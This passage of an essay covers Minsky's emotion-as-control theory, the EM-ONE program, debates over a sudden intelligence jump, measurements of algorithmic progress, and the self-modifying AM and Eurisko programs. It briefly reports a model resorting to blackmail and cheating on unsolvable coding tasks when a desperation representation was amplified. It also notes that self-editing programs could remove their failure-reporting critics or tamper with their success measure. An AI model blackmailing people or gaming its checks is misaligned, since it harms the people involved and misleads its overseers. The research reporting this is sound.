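Minsky thought anger works mostly by turning mental resources off, though people often think of it as something added to reason. An angry person's brain turns off much of what it uses for looking ahead, for tact and for comparing long-range plans. It also turns on a few resources that speed up action, but most of the speed comes from what is turned off. Fear and hunger work in a similar way with different sets of resources. Love turns resources off too. When a man calls his new sweetheart "unbelievably perfect", Minsky took it to mean that no sensible person would believe it.

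A flash of anger can be useful because it may solve a problem that careful thought has only made more complicated. After an hour of trying to get a wardrobe up the stairs, Anna might lose her temper and saw the frame in half. She would get the wardrobe upstairs, but the critics that would have flagged the damage would have been off when she cut it.

The psychologist William James would have disagreed with this account, because he argued that if you take away the racing heart and clenched teeth, only a cold judgement is left. Minsky replied that the process must begin in the brain. In his view, the body shows other people what state someone is in and keeps that state going long enough for the person to act. If he was right, a machine without a body could instead use a stored setting that lasts for some time and then fades.

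A patient whom the neurologist Antonio Damasio called Elliot provides evidence that thinking needs such controls. Elliot lost parts of his frontal lobes during an operation on a tumour. He still seemed intelligent, but if someone asked him to sort documents, he might spend the whole day reading one of them, or deciding whether to sort them by name, subject, size, date or weight. He could not plan the hours ahead. Damasio saw no sadness, impatience or frustration in him during many hours of conversation, and suggested that this loss of emotion might have contributed to his bad decisions.

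Minsky reversed this explanation, suggesting that the operation had perhaps damaged some of Elliot's critics or their connections. Without a critic to detect that he was making no progress, nothing would switch him to another way of thinking or set off the large changes that people recognise as emotions. The same damage would then explain both his poor decisions and his missing emotions. Elliot's case can't settle which explanation is right, because the damage came before both symptoms. But on either explanation, he kept most of his knowledge and lost much of his ability to use it. One patient is weak evidence, though the case suggests that a machine could have all the knowledge Lenat wanted to type into Cyc and still spend all day on the first part of a task.

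### Six levels

In *Part V. Levels of Mental Activities*, Minsky (2005) arranged the mind's resources in six levels, each built on the one below. His example is Joan, who is crossing a street to deliver a report when she hears a car. She decides to run, and later remembers her injured knee.

| Level | What happens in Joan's mind |
|---|---|
| Instinctive reactions | She hears a sound and turns her head. |
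| Learned reactions | She sees the car and reacts to it as a danger. |
| Deliberative thinking | She compares crossing with going back. |
| Reflective thinking | She thinks over the decision she made. |
| Self-reflective thinking | She is uneasy about being late, which means keeping track of her own plans. |
| Self-conscious reflection | She wonders what her friends would have thought, and whether she lived up to her ideals. |

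The levels help one another. Joan can't have learned by trial and error that cars are dangerous, since an error would probably have killed her. Either she worked it out or someone told her, and both require more than the two lowest levels. Minsky was not attached to the exact number of levels. When readers asked whether reflective and self-reflective thinking needed separate levels, he replied in 2008, "probably not".

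### Critics that repair other critics

The upper levels connect this theory to self-improvement. After solving a hard problem, people tend to remember the answer, but Minsky thought they would often do better to ask what had kept them from finding it sooner. Forming a new critic that recognises any long, stiff object in front of a short gap and suggests taking it apart would help Anna more than remembering the angle at which this wardrobe goes round this turn. She might gain still more by asking why she began with the sofa, because the answer could change how she chooses analogies in general.

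A system that did this would be debugging its own thinking. It would also meet, on a small scale, the two conditions for self-improvement that Minsky set in 1966. Its higher critics would have a partial model of how the lower ones work, and they could detect an improvement by checking which failures no longer occur.

When critics edit other critics, they change which methods the system uses and when it uses them, but they don't redesign the system. The number of levels, the form of its memory and the procedure that matches critics to problems all stay the same. The boundary is not firm, because critics are themselves pieces of program, and one that can rewrite another might be able to rewrite anything. Still, editing critics and redesigning the system require different knowledge. To find that a prediction failed because it left out a known fact, a critic needs a record of what the system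 did. Inventing a better way to match critics to problems or to remember would require the system to understand why such methods work, which is a research problem in AI. Whether a better architecture could then cause a sudden jump is a separate question.

Editing critics is also risky. Minsky warned that a bad change to a person's critics could take over more and more of the mind, "like a mental malignancy". A critic that can edit others could also remove the ones that report failures, much as some programs have tampered with their own measure of success.

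### Two robots and a table

Minsky's student Push Singh built the first implementation of these ideas. His MIT doctoral thesis, *EM-ONE* (Singh 2005), had Sloman as one of its readers. It describes a program that controls two simulated robots, Green and Pink, each with one arm that can pick up sticks and boards.

EM-ONE's knowledge consists of short stories. In one, Green wants a stick that Pink is holding and grasps it. Pink concludes that Green wants the stick, and lets go. The program can extract several pieces of common sense from this story: to hold a thing, you can try grasping it; if you grasp a thing, others may conclude that you want it; and if they do, they may let you have it. Singh preferred stories to general rules because a story shows what a fact is useful for and when it applies.

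Critics use the stories as precedents. Reactive critics propose actions, deliberative critics predict what the actions would lead to, and reflective critics look for the causes of mistakes. A separate group, the metacritics, decides which of the others should run. In the thesis's main example they build a table:

1. Green wants a table and finds no story about getting one. A metacritic restates the goal, using a story in which a table is a board with four sticks attached. Two of the sticks are already in place.
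2. A reactive critic finds a story in which someone attaches a stick to a board, and proposes doing the same.
3. Deliberative critics consider what might follow. Pink could pull the stick off again, but Pink is too far away. Green goes ahead.
4. The stick does not go on, because there is no room for it under the board.
5. A reflective critic searches the record of Green's reasoning for the mistake and corrects it. Green now rejects the same action in advance and calls for help.
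6. Pink sees Green holding a stick. Taking the table apart and putting it together seem equally likely, and by chance Pink picks the wrong one and starts to remove a leg.
7. Green works out that Pink never saw the first attempt, and repeats it while Pink watches. Pink lifts the board and Green attaches the leg.

The fifth step is the one that matters for self-improvement. EM-ONE already had a story showing that a stick must fit beneath a board before anyone can attach it. According to the record, no critic had used this story when predicting what would happen. The reflective critic therefore changed a metacritic so that it would check the story in future, and the program stopped making the mistake. This is real self-debugging, but on a very small scale, because the program already contained the fact it needed and Singh had written the critic that looked for it.

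Singh reported that the ten scenes of the example ran separately, each with its own network of critics. Singh manually entered the starting conditions for each scene, using the simulator's output and what remained from earlier scenes, and manually passed the chosen actions back to the simulator. The stories and critics were made for this example, though many of the critics were used in more than one scene. EM-ONE did not learn new stories from experience or form new critics from its failures, and Singh listed both as future work.

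The list also included the most informative test, which is to turn off the reflective layer, then the deliberative layer as well, and measure how much worse the program does. Singh expected each layer to help in the long run. Without this test, EM-ONE shows that someone can build a program with layers of critics, but not that the layers make it more capable. Singh, Minsky and Sloman had also suggested a series of harder tests. The first is to fetch a box from a high shelf using a ladder already in place, and a later one is to build a ladder from loose parts and explain why nobody should climb it.

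The thesis describes six layers, but Singh implemented only the reactive, deliberative and reflective ones. Minsky also said in 2008 that the prototype had "the first three levels". But Singh combined instinctive and learned reactions, which are separate levels in Minsky's draft, so the prototype's third layer corresponds to the draft's fourth level. Singh also gave ideals their own layer at the top.

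### Minsky's forecast of 2008

Singh died in 2006, and Minsky said that no one with the same abilities had appeared since. Minsky was trying to assemble a group to build the full architecture but had found no funding. He suspected that if the project went ahead, it might produce a prototype within five or six years that could do some of what a four-year-old does. Other people could then add critics and selectors, and "maybe the thing would grow", but he said there was "no predicting how long" that would take.

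This forecast is very different from the words that *Life* printed in 1970. It starts from a small child rather than an average adult, and it covers only some of the child's abilities. The machine grows because people add parts to it. Minsky complained that no one could combine two existing AI systems, and he wanted an architecture that would let many researchers contribute to the same machine. He also expected the first two or three hundred versions of any smart machine to be full of bugs. He did think that if humanity survived the next half century, it would see machines whose right to citizenship was a serious question. But although he had a fairly definite design for emotion-like control by then, he did not predict that it would make a machine rapidly improve itself.

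### Interrupts and emotions in language models

Language models have no list of critics written by a programmer, but something like critics can appear in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model called R1-Zero, trained mainly by rewarding correct final answers. As training went on, the model wrote longer chains of reasoning in which it stopped, questioned a step and tried another approach, though nobody had programmed it to do so. Its score on a demanding American mathematics competition rose from about 16 to 71 per cent. But training changed the whole model, so the rise does not show how much this rethinking contributed.

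Researchers at Stanford and elsewhere tried a simpler experiment early in 2025. Whenever their model was about to stop reasoning, a program added the word "Wait" to make it continue. This is about the crudest interrupt possible, since it fires whether or not anything has gone wrong. It raised the model's score on the same competition slightly, from 50 to 57 per cent, or two more correct answers out of thirty.

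Changing a model's representations of emotion has had clearer effects on its behavior. In 2026 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, identified patterns of internal activity in one of them that correspond to concepts such as desperation and calm. When they strengthened the pattern for desperation, the model resorted to blackmail more often in a staged scenario and cheated more often on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly. Strengthening the pattern for calm had the opposite effect. These patterns influence which method a model uses under pressure, roughly as Minsky thought anger does in people. The results do not show that the patterns make a model more capable, since cheating on a task does not demonstrate greater ability, or that the model feels anything.

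The kind of self-monitoring that Minsky's upper levels need was still unreliable in the models of 2025. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic planted concepts in models' internal activity and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best models in these tests, detected and named the planted concept about one time in five. It therefore has some access to its own workings, but that access is hardly reliable enough for a critic to find faults there.

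### What control adds to common sense

A calculation by Minsky gives an idea of how much good control can be worth. Suppose that a solution takes 20 steps, with two choices at each step. The number of paths to search depends on the method:

- Searching forwards from the start, there are 2²⁰ paths, or about a million.
- Searching from both ends at once, each search has to go only 10 steps before they meet. If there are also two choices at each step backwards, that makes 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 paths, about 500 times fewer.
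- With a correct guess at the halfway point, the problem becomes four searches of 5 steps each. That makes 4 × 2⁵ = 128 paths, about 8,000 times fewer than at the start.

Even fifty wrong guesses at the halfway point would add only about 6,400 paths. In this example, choosing the right method helps more than a thousandfold increase in speed. Real problems are seldom this simple, and Minsky noted that a search backwards from the goal may have many more branches.

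This takes both control and common sense. A critic detects that the forward search is hopeless and switches to looking for a halfway point, but guessing where that point might be takes everyday knowledge. A machine with both could plausibly keep itself studying for a long time, dropping the methods that fail and returning to the ones that work. That would meet the second requirement of the 1970 prediction and make the first, learning without a teacher, much easier to meet.

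But the gain is limited, because however well a machine chooses, it still has to carry out the 20 steps and check the result. Once it usually picks the best method it has, better choosing can add little, and further progress has to come from new methods. Minsky considered the ability to invent new ways to think the most outstanding human trait. His critics and selectors explain how a mind might choose among the ways it already has, but they explain much less about where a new one would come from.

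## Whether a better architecture could bring a sudden jump

New ways of thinking could come from a change in architecture, the overall design of a mind's parts, their connections and what controls them. Some researchers believe that present machines lack one important design idea, and that a machine with it would pass quickly from ordinary ability to superintelligence. If so, the 1970 prediction could come true in an altered form, in which the idea that gave a machine an average person's understanding would also take it far beyond that level. Otherwise, people or machines would have to find separate improvements for each stage above the average.

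### The chimpanzee comparison

The main evidence for a missing idea comes from human evolution. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the economist Robin Hanson argued about it in blog posts in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) reprints the posts with a transcript of their in-person debate in 2011.

In one post, Yudkowsky imagined two observers who watch the first humans appear. The sceptic notes that chimpanzees share 95 per cent of their genome with humans, and expects them to be 95 per cent as good at trading ideas. The sceptic is plainly wrong, but the believer can only guess why. Perhaps learning in childhood compounds, or slightly better abstractions let a mind search much faster. Perhaps "a single missing gear" holds chimpanzees back. Or perhaps human ancestors went through many changes, each leading to the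 next. Only the missing gear is a single design idea, so the comparison shows that a modest genetic change can have an enormous effect, but not that one idea was responsible.

In 2011 Yudkowsky added an argument based on brain size. A human brain is about four times as large as a chimpanzee's, yet four chimpanzees can't compete with one human. He inferred that extra capacity inside one mind, which a machine could add, is worth far more than the same capacity divided among minds that can only talk to each other.

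Hanson accepted that early humans had evolved important brain innovations. He argued that these could not spread to chimpanzees because the two species did not exchange genes, whereas people copy one another's inventions, which limits the inventor's lead. Yudkowsky replied that no human could install a better brain algorithm copied from an AI. Hanson answered that other AIs could. This part of the dispute is about who would hold the lead, which matters little here because a sudden jump could happen even if every AI shared in it.

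In a passage reprinted in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016), Hanson argued that humans beat other primates mainly by sharing culture. Culture plausibly has a threshold, so a small difference in brains could have been enough to produce the human lead. For example, suppose that each generation invents ten useful skills and passes on a fixed share *p* of everything it knows. The stock of skills then levels off at 10/(1 − *p*), which is 100 skills if *p* is 90 per cent and 1,000 if it is 99 per cent, although nobody has become any better at inventing.

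The timing fits this account fairly well. People with roughly modern anatomy appeared about 300,000 years ago, and farming began about 12,000 years ago. People with brains much like ours lived by hunting and gathering for more than nine-tenths of their history.

A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2* objected that many arguments against a jump prove too much, because they would also rule out the human lead over other animals. Hanson can answer that this lead came from culture. A language model takes in humanity's accumulated culture during training, so it can't gain the same advantage a second time. Machines could still gain from perfect copying. A person who masters a trade can pass it on only by teaching, while a developer can copy a trained model exactly, skills included. If machines made discoveries, copying would help them build on those discoveries.

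### Content against architecture

Hanson also doubted that architecture explains much of what a mind can do. In 2008 he defended Cyc and the assumption behind it, which Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha had stated in 1993. They wrote that researchers could get only so far by adjusting an empty architecture, and that somebody would eventually have to supply the content. If that was right, a clever redesign would not cause a sudden jump in a machine's abilities.

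Yudkowsky proposed testing a program by replacing every English name in it with a random string and seeing what it can still do. IBM's chess program Deep Blue would play just as well. Cyc might still be able to count, but nothing would connect its other symbols to the world. Hanson replied that a person who had every word replaced with a random one couldn't hold a conversation either.

Language models have since shown that Yudkowsky and Hanson were each partly right. A machine needs a good way of learning before content is much use to it, as Yudkowsky argued, but it also needs a huge amount of content, as Hanson argued. The number that stands for a word in a language model is arbitrary, so before training the model is in the same condition as Cyc would be after Yudkowsky's test. It becomes able to converse by learning which symbols go together.

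By 2011 Yudkowsky had sharpened the objection, arguing that even if content is what matters, there might be a master trick for producing it. Science looks like one, since chemists and biologists use the same experimental method without having to invent it separately. Hanson answered that economists had measured innovation and found that most of it consists of small gains, as when locomotives slowly became faster and used less fuel. Yudkowsky expected small gains too, but only after a few large insights.

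Hanson ended by comparing a mind to New York. Land in and around the city was worth about $5.5 trillion in 2002, mainly because of how people had organised themselves there, and no theory of cities would let anyone design a better New York from scratch. Yudkowsky ended by comparing a mind to a car, a machine with a few major parts and a definite function. A language model resembles both. Its design can be described in a few dozen pages, but its parameters hold a mass of detail that nobody fully understands. Developers can train a new model, with all its detail, in a few months, much faster than anyone could rebuild a city, so the need to recreate that detail would not delay a better learning method for long.

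### A simple core steered by drives

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain, made the fullest recent case for a jump in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He argued that the human cortex has a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. The cortex is the brain's folded outer layer, with roughly 100 million similar units. In Byrnes's view, it starts out knowing almost nothing and learns nearly everything. Older parts of the brain supply innate drives, such as hunger, pain and curiosity, which steer what the cortex learns to do. These drives set a mind's priorities, which is one of the jobs of emotion-like control, but the learning core does the thinking.

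The argument runs as follows:

1. The brain's design has to fit into a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change it after humans and chimpanzees separated. The part that makes people intelligent must therefore be fairly simple.
2. That one design produced farming, science and rockets. Nobody had to redesign the brain for each new field.
3. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories of the cortex, and no simulation based on them does anything very useful. An important learning method is therefore still waiting for someone to find it.
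4. Language models get most of their ability from imitating human text. Developers make up for the missing core with computing power and research labour.
5. A machine with the core would have to work its way up to human understanding by itself. Anything that could stop it from going further would already have stopped it from getting that far.
6. Its builders could then give it more neurons, more speed, stronger curiosity and a million copies.

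Byrnes expects that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence will take between zero and thirty person-years of research, spread over two years at most. By contrast, *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, has millions of person-years of research between the same two points. Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train such a machine and run it at human speed. He expects someone to find the design in 5 to 25 years, but he is very uncertain about this.

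Byrnes's argument does not rely on recursive self-improvement. By the time a machine is excellent at AI research, he argues, the same core will have made it excellent at everything else, so improving itself would only shorten a rise that was already nearly over. This reverses the order of events in Good's argument. Common sense also has no special role in Byrnes's account, because the machine would pass the level of an average adult on its way to much greater ability.

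The large amount of money at stake doesn't guarantee that somebody would have found the core by now. In 2025 Byrnes compared it to the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that was then still unsolved after more than 160 years, despite a million-dollar prize. But Byrnes also expected language models to help find the next design only in the way that search engines and other software tools help researchers now. If language models come to do more of the research themselves, they could well do much of the work needed to find a new architecture, and the jump would then result from the progress already under way.

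### Whether weaker versions would come first

The argument depends mostly on the claim that nothing would hold the machine at human level. Byrnes supports this claim with AlphaZero, a program from the company DeepMind that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. He says it took a lot of work to get such a program to the level of a skilled human and very little more to get it far beyond that level. Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, disputed this and several other points in the comments on *Foom and Doom 1*.

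Greenblatt estimated that an AlphaZero-like program needs 30 to 300 times as much computing to go from a skilled player, roughly in the top 2 per cent, to one far above the world champion. How quickly a developer could get that much depends on how much the skilled version already uses. A developer who had been using one graphics card could rent 300 within a day. If the skilled version already used all of the largest data centre in the world, a 300-fold increase would take years. The computing used to train notable AI models has grown about fourfold a year, and at that rate a 30-fold increase would take about two and a half years and a 300-fold increase about four.

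Byrnes's case therefore depends on the claim about the gaming card. Greenblatt expects the first working version of a new design to be inefficient, perhaps needing a thousand times as much computing as a brain. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody would have trained a weaker system on a huge cluster, and that system would already be automating large parts of AI research. He also argues that a simple idea can take years to make work. He thinks a 30-page guide could convey the core of modern language models, yet it took years of research to get from those core ideas to the present models. He expects the rise to take between six months and a few years, and possibly a decade.

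Developers could also combine a new design with existing ones, for example by having a brain-like system also imitate human text. It would then become useful earlier, at a lower level of ability. Byrnes doubts that this would help. He argues that if a module in Alice's brain made her repeat whatever she heard Bob say, she would lose the habit of asking what Bob meant, and would learn less. Greenblatt replied that people learn from what others say and write, and that a machine exposed to far more text could get more out of it.

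Evolution gives another reason to expect useful early versions. Another commenter argued that evolution can only keep changes that help at once, so the brain must consist of many innovations that were each useful when they appeared. The commenter conceded that one of them might still account for most of the value. A good reply is that copying a brain may be like copying a steam engine. Inventors developed steam engines in small steps from cruder machines, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may find that nothing works until the last piece is in. People who copy the brain could also find that nothing works until the end, even though the brain evolved through useful steps.

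Byrnes's argument makes it quite likely that a much more efficient learning method exists, because people learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the words a language model needs. It gives much less reason to think the first version would run on a gaming graphics card. Byrnes bases that claim on estimates of how much computation the brain does, and nobody has yet built a machine that could test it.

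### LeCun's six modules

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, also thinks that language models have the wrong design, but expects gradual progress. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, asked how machines could learn as efficiently as animals and people do, and proposed an architecture in reply. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* lists its six modules. Here is how they might work in a robot that has to clear a table with a full glass on it:

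| Module | Its job | In the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Configurator | Sets up the other modules for the task | Makes perception concentrate on dishes |
| Perception | Estimates the state of the world | A full glass is standing near the edge |
| World model | Predicts future states | If the robot pulls the cloth, the glass will fall |
| Cost | Computes "discomfort" | A spill would be very uncomfortable |
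| Actor | Looks for the best sequence of actions | Lift the glass first, then pull the cloth |
| Short-term memory | Stores states and their costs | The last glass tipped over when the arm moved fast |

The robot can try out a plan in the world model before it moves. LeCun wants every module to be differentiable, so that the system can calculate how a small change in an action would change the predicted discomfort. It can then adjust the plan bit by bit until the predicted discomfort is as low as possible. For familiar tasks, the actor can skip this planning and react directly.

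The cost module behaves somewhat like emotion. One part is fixed and acts like pain or hunger. The other, which LeCun calls a critic, learns to predict future discomfort. He compares its predictions to fear and elation. Minsky's critics do a different job, but the configurator resembles his selector because it prepares the whole system for a particular task.

In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun rejected the idea that someone will discover a secret, turn on a machine and suddenly have human-level intelligence. He argued that a machine has to learn from video how the world works, remember what it has seen, and plan at several levels of detail. Researchers have not fully solved any of these problems, and they must then make the solutions work together. LeCun thought this would take at least a decade. At the end of 2025 he left Meta to start a company that develops world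 models.

These reasons suggest that the design will develop slowly, but its capability could still rise suddenly at the end. If five modules worked well and the sixth limited the whole system, fixing the sixth would bring a large improvement at once. Such a jump is less likely if a rough version of each module is useful, as rough versions of perception already are. Byrnes and LeCun agree about language models and differ mainly over whether intelligence has one central hard problem or several.

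### Where past progress came from

The history of AI offers some evidence on how much a new design can do. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that general methods that make good use of more computing have repeatedly beaten methods based on human knowledge of a subject. In chess, massive search beat programs that imitated how experts think, and general methods also won in Go, speech recognition and vision. Sutton singled out search and learning as the two methods that keep improving as computing gets cheaper.

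This is a strong argument against hand-built minds, including Cyc. It is harder to use against Byrnes, who also wants a simple and general learning method. But Sutton attributes the benefit of such a method largely to cheaper computing, and computing gets cheaper over years.

Several studies have tried to measure how much each new method contributed by estimating how many times less computing it needs to reach the same performance. Because such gains multiply, researchers use logarithms to divide the credit, so a tenfold gain counts half as much as a hundredfold one. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that better algorithms had cut the computing needed by a factor of about 20,000 in nine years. They credited a factor of seven to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. That is about 20 per cent of the total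 (log 7 / log 20,000), or nearly two years of progress.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, reached a very different figure by training small models with and without each improvement. Most improvements gave less than a factor of two, and together they gave less than ten. The transformer was the exception, because its advantage over the LSTM, the older design it replaced, grew with the amount of computing. At an easy performance target it needed about 8 times less computing, and at a harder one 29 times less. Extended to the training runs of 2023, the trend gives these factors:

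| Change | Factor | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 | 72% |
| A better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else measured | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

These results suggest that progress in design comes in bursts, with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of architecture. But they are far from certain, because the largest model had only 29 million parameters. The figures for 2023 therefore depend on extending a trend a very long way, and a small error in its slope would change them a lot.

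Neither of the studies above directly measured the effect of better training text. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued from experience that better text accounts for much of what people call algorithmic progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by combining public training recipes from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. Better text reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

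This conflicts less with Gundlach's result than it seems to. Patel and Han's oldest recipe, GPT-2, was already a transformer, so their comparison leaves out the switch to transformers, the architecture change that mattered most. Both studies find that later design changes gave less than a factor of ten. Patel and Han also trained small models, which probably benefit more from carefully chosen text than large ones. They add that much design work has kept very large training runs from breaking down, which their measure does not capture.

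Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, used this history to argue for a jump. Nanochat, a small model that costs about $73 to train, matches GPT-2, which cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. He suggested that this roughly 600-fold saving might break down into a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from fitting the program to the hardware and 8 from better training text. If learning methods improved only fivefold in seven years, researchers must have got close to the limit of their design quite early, and they might reach the limit of the next design just as fast.

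Byrnes calls this weak evidence, and it has another problem. Language models approached their best efficiency long before their best ability. GPT-2 could barely write a consistent story, and its successors became capable only as developers added computing power and training text over several years. Byrnes replies that a brain-like machine would need little of either, but this again depends on his claim about the gaming card.

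The most recent large change has been to train models by rewarding them for reasoning their way to correct answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, driven by these reasoning models. A new method can therefore speed up progress without producing superintelligence in one step.

### Designs that pay off only at scale

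Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that designs whose advantage grows with computing power can be part of a plausible case for or against an intelligence explosion driven by software alone, depending on what else a person assumes.

Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that researchers have overlooked designs that do worse than current ones in small tests but better in the largest training runs. Suppose a new design needs twice as much computing as the current one in a small test, the same amount at a hundred times that size, and a tenth as much in the largest training runs. Most researchers would drop it after the small test. If a leading company tried it at full size anyway, the whole tenfold gain would arrive with a single model. The large data centres that companies have already built make such a jump more likely, because nobody would have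 to wait for more chips.

But a tenfold gain equals only about twenty months of the usual growth in computing. Even the transformer's estimated 352-fold advantage would have equaled only about four years of growth if it had arrived all at once. It came gradually, because the advantage was much smaller on the computers of 2017 and grew as developers built larger ones. Gains of this size would transform the industry, but a jump from average human ability to superintelligence would probably require a larger gain, or several close together.

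Such designs also count against the claim that common sense is enough on its own. A machine limited to the computer it started on could not tell a design that fails from one that works only at a thousand times the size, so it might find the missing idea, test it, and discard it.

### Findings that would decide it

| Question | Favours a jump | Favours a gradual rise |
|---|---|---|
| Are incomplete versions of a new design useful? | No, almost nothing works until the last part is in place | Yes, especially in combination with language models |
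| How much computing does the first version with an average adult's abilities need? | A few ordinary chips | A large data centre |
| How does it learn a new field? | It works the field out alone from a little experience | Developers supply new data and training for each field |
| What produces most of the gains? | One or two changes of architecture, with immediate effect | Better data, many small changes, and designs that improve as computing grows |

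So far the evidence fits the right-hand column better. The transformer is an important exception, since it probably contributed more than all the smaller changes to language model design combined, and it makes another large step quite plausible. The strongest evidence for a jump would be a small machine that learned to do most of what an ordinary adult can do, from scratch and without imitating human text. Nobody has built one. If someone did, the learning method would be the cause of whatever followed, and common sense would be one of its early products.

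## Programs that rewrite themselves

The third requirement of the 1970 prediction is that the machine improve its own program, so that it need not wait for people to find a better design. Since the 1970s, researchers have built programs that do this on a small scale. Such a program needs access to its own code, a way to propose changes, and a test that identifies better versions. Access is easy to provide because code is text in a file. Good proposals and good tests are much harder to get, and a weakness in one means the other must be better.

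Suppose one in a hundred proposed changes is an improvement, and the test accepts every improvement but also 2 per cent of the bad changes. Out of a hundred proposals, the program keeps one good change and about two bad ones, so it probably gets worse. If ten in a hundred are improvements, the program using the same test keeps ten good changes and still only about two bad ones.

### AM and Eurisko

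Before starting Cyc, Douglas Lenat wrote two of the best-known discovery programs. Lenat (1976), in *Discovery in Mathematics as Heuristic Search*, described the first, AM, which developed new mathematical concepts from old ones. Lenat supplied it with a large body of heuristics, or rules of thumb. AM worked in a loop:

1. It took the most promising task from a list, such as finding examples of a certain concept.
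2. It ran the heuristics that applied to the task. One might suggest a more general version of a concept that had very few examples.
3. Other heuristics scored the results for usefulness and interest.
4. AM added the best results to its stock of concepts and put new tasks on the list.

AM started with basic ideas about sets and rediscovered prime numbers and Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. After that, it discovered little more. The heuristics that had worked well for sets worked poorly in number theory, and AM could change its concepts but could not change its heuristics or write new ones.

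The second program, Eurisko, could change both, since it stored each heuristic in the same form as any other concept. A rule for finding extreme examples of numbers could therefore also find extreme examples of rules. In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) explained that each concept had a score called Worth, between 0 and 1,000, which rose or fell depending on how well the concept had performed. In one war game, the energy gun started with a score of 500. Its score fell to 100 after dozens of simulated battles showed that a player could buy enough armour to make ships immune to energy guns. Eurisko also produced a rule against buying large numbers of any weapon that can never hit at a particular range. Lenat thought this was a good rule, although range was not the main problem with energy guns.

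Rules that worked on other rules took a lot of computation to run. A program can judge a new mathematical concept from a few examples, but to judge a new heuristic, it may have to produce a dozen concepts with the heuristic and test each one. Lenat put the difference at about a factor of ten. Eurisko could also edit the code that decided what to work on next, and this always caused bugs. Lenat blamed the program's inadequate mastery of programming and of how learning works. This failure would be expected from Minsky's first condition of 1966, that a program must understand its own problem-solving.

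Eurisko's best-known success came in Traveller, a game in which each player spends a trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. More than a hundred pages of rules set out the costs of armour, weapons, agility and fuel. Lenat entered 146 concepts from the game by hand, and Eurisko tested designs in simulated battles. In July 1981 its fleet won all six rounds of the national tournament, although nobody on the project had played the game before or seen it played. The organisers then changed the rules, which made most of the fleet's odd features useless, but Eurisko won again in 1982 with a new fleet. Lenat gave himself about 60 per cent of the credit for the first win and thought neither he nor the program could have managed it alone.

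A game suited Eurisko because a computer can play it and determine the winner. *The Nature of Heuristics*, a report from the same project, says that a program can collect its own data in few fields besides games, mathematics and programming. Heuristics are another such field, because a program can record how well its own rules perform.

### Why the discoveries ran out

Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, looked for the cause in how the programs represented what they knew. AM stored each concept as a short piece of code in Lisp, a programming language John McCarthy built on mathematical foundations. It made new concepts by changing the code slightly. For example, a short Lisp program can test whether two lists are equal by checking whether their first items match and doing the same for the rest. Deleting the check on the items leaves a program that tests whether the lists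 have the same length, which is the basic idea of counting. Small changes to Lisp code often produced sensible mathematics because Lisp was so well suited to the subject.

But when Lenat applied the same kinds of change to a heuristic written as a single block of Lisp code, the result was almost always useless or worse. He therefore designed a new language that split each heuristic into dozens of labelled slots for its conditions, actions and other properties. A small change to one slot usually produced a heuristic that at least made sense.

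Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalled that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines close, but that no generation of automated super-mathematicians followed. He concluded from Eurisko that a discovery program needs a close match between the form and meaning of what it writes. People had supplied most of that match, first through Lisp and then through the slots, although Eurisko added some new kinds of slot itself. A program that kept entering new fields would have to keep inventing languages suited to them, which is much harder than making small changes in a language that already works.

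### Minsky's three obstacles

Minsky came to a similar view in his 2005 draft. Several projects had tried to build a "baby-machine" that would begin with simple learning and develop better methods by itself. Each made progress at first and then stopped extending itself. He suspected that this was usually because the machine failed to develop good new ways to represent knowledge. He listed three obstacles such a machine would have to overcome.

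He called the first the Optimization Paradox: the better a system already works, the more likely any change is to make it worse. If a design has a hundred yes-or-no settings and 50 are right, switching one at random has an even chance of helping. Once 95 are right, the chance is one in twenty.

According to the Investment Principle, the better a method works, the more a system relies on it and the less it tends to develop another. A new method usually gives worse results until the system has practised it. People who type quickly with two fingers, for example, slow down when they start learning to use all ten. A program that keeps only immediate improvements would drop the new method before practice could improve it.

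According to the Parallel Processing Paradox, changes are more likely to have serious side effects when the parts of a system interact more. Suppose changing one part has a 5 per cent chance of upsetting each part connected to it. The change does no harm 86 per cent of the time if three parts are connected (0.95³), but only 21 per cent of the time if thirty are.

In 2005 Minsky wrote that a system that gets better may find it "increasingly harder to find more ways to improve itself". This was far less hopeful than his words of 1966 and the disputed ones of 1970. He still thought people could build efficient self-improving machines, but only after learning more about the equipment human brains start with for developing new representations.

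Minsky's remedy was to divide the machine into parts that can evolve separately, as the body's organs do. In the example above, reducing the connections from thirty to three would make a change about four times as likely to be harmless. Dividing the machine helps much less with the other two obstacles. It can also make later reorganisation harder, because changing the boundaries between parts affects all of them.

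### A machine that waits for proof

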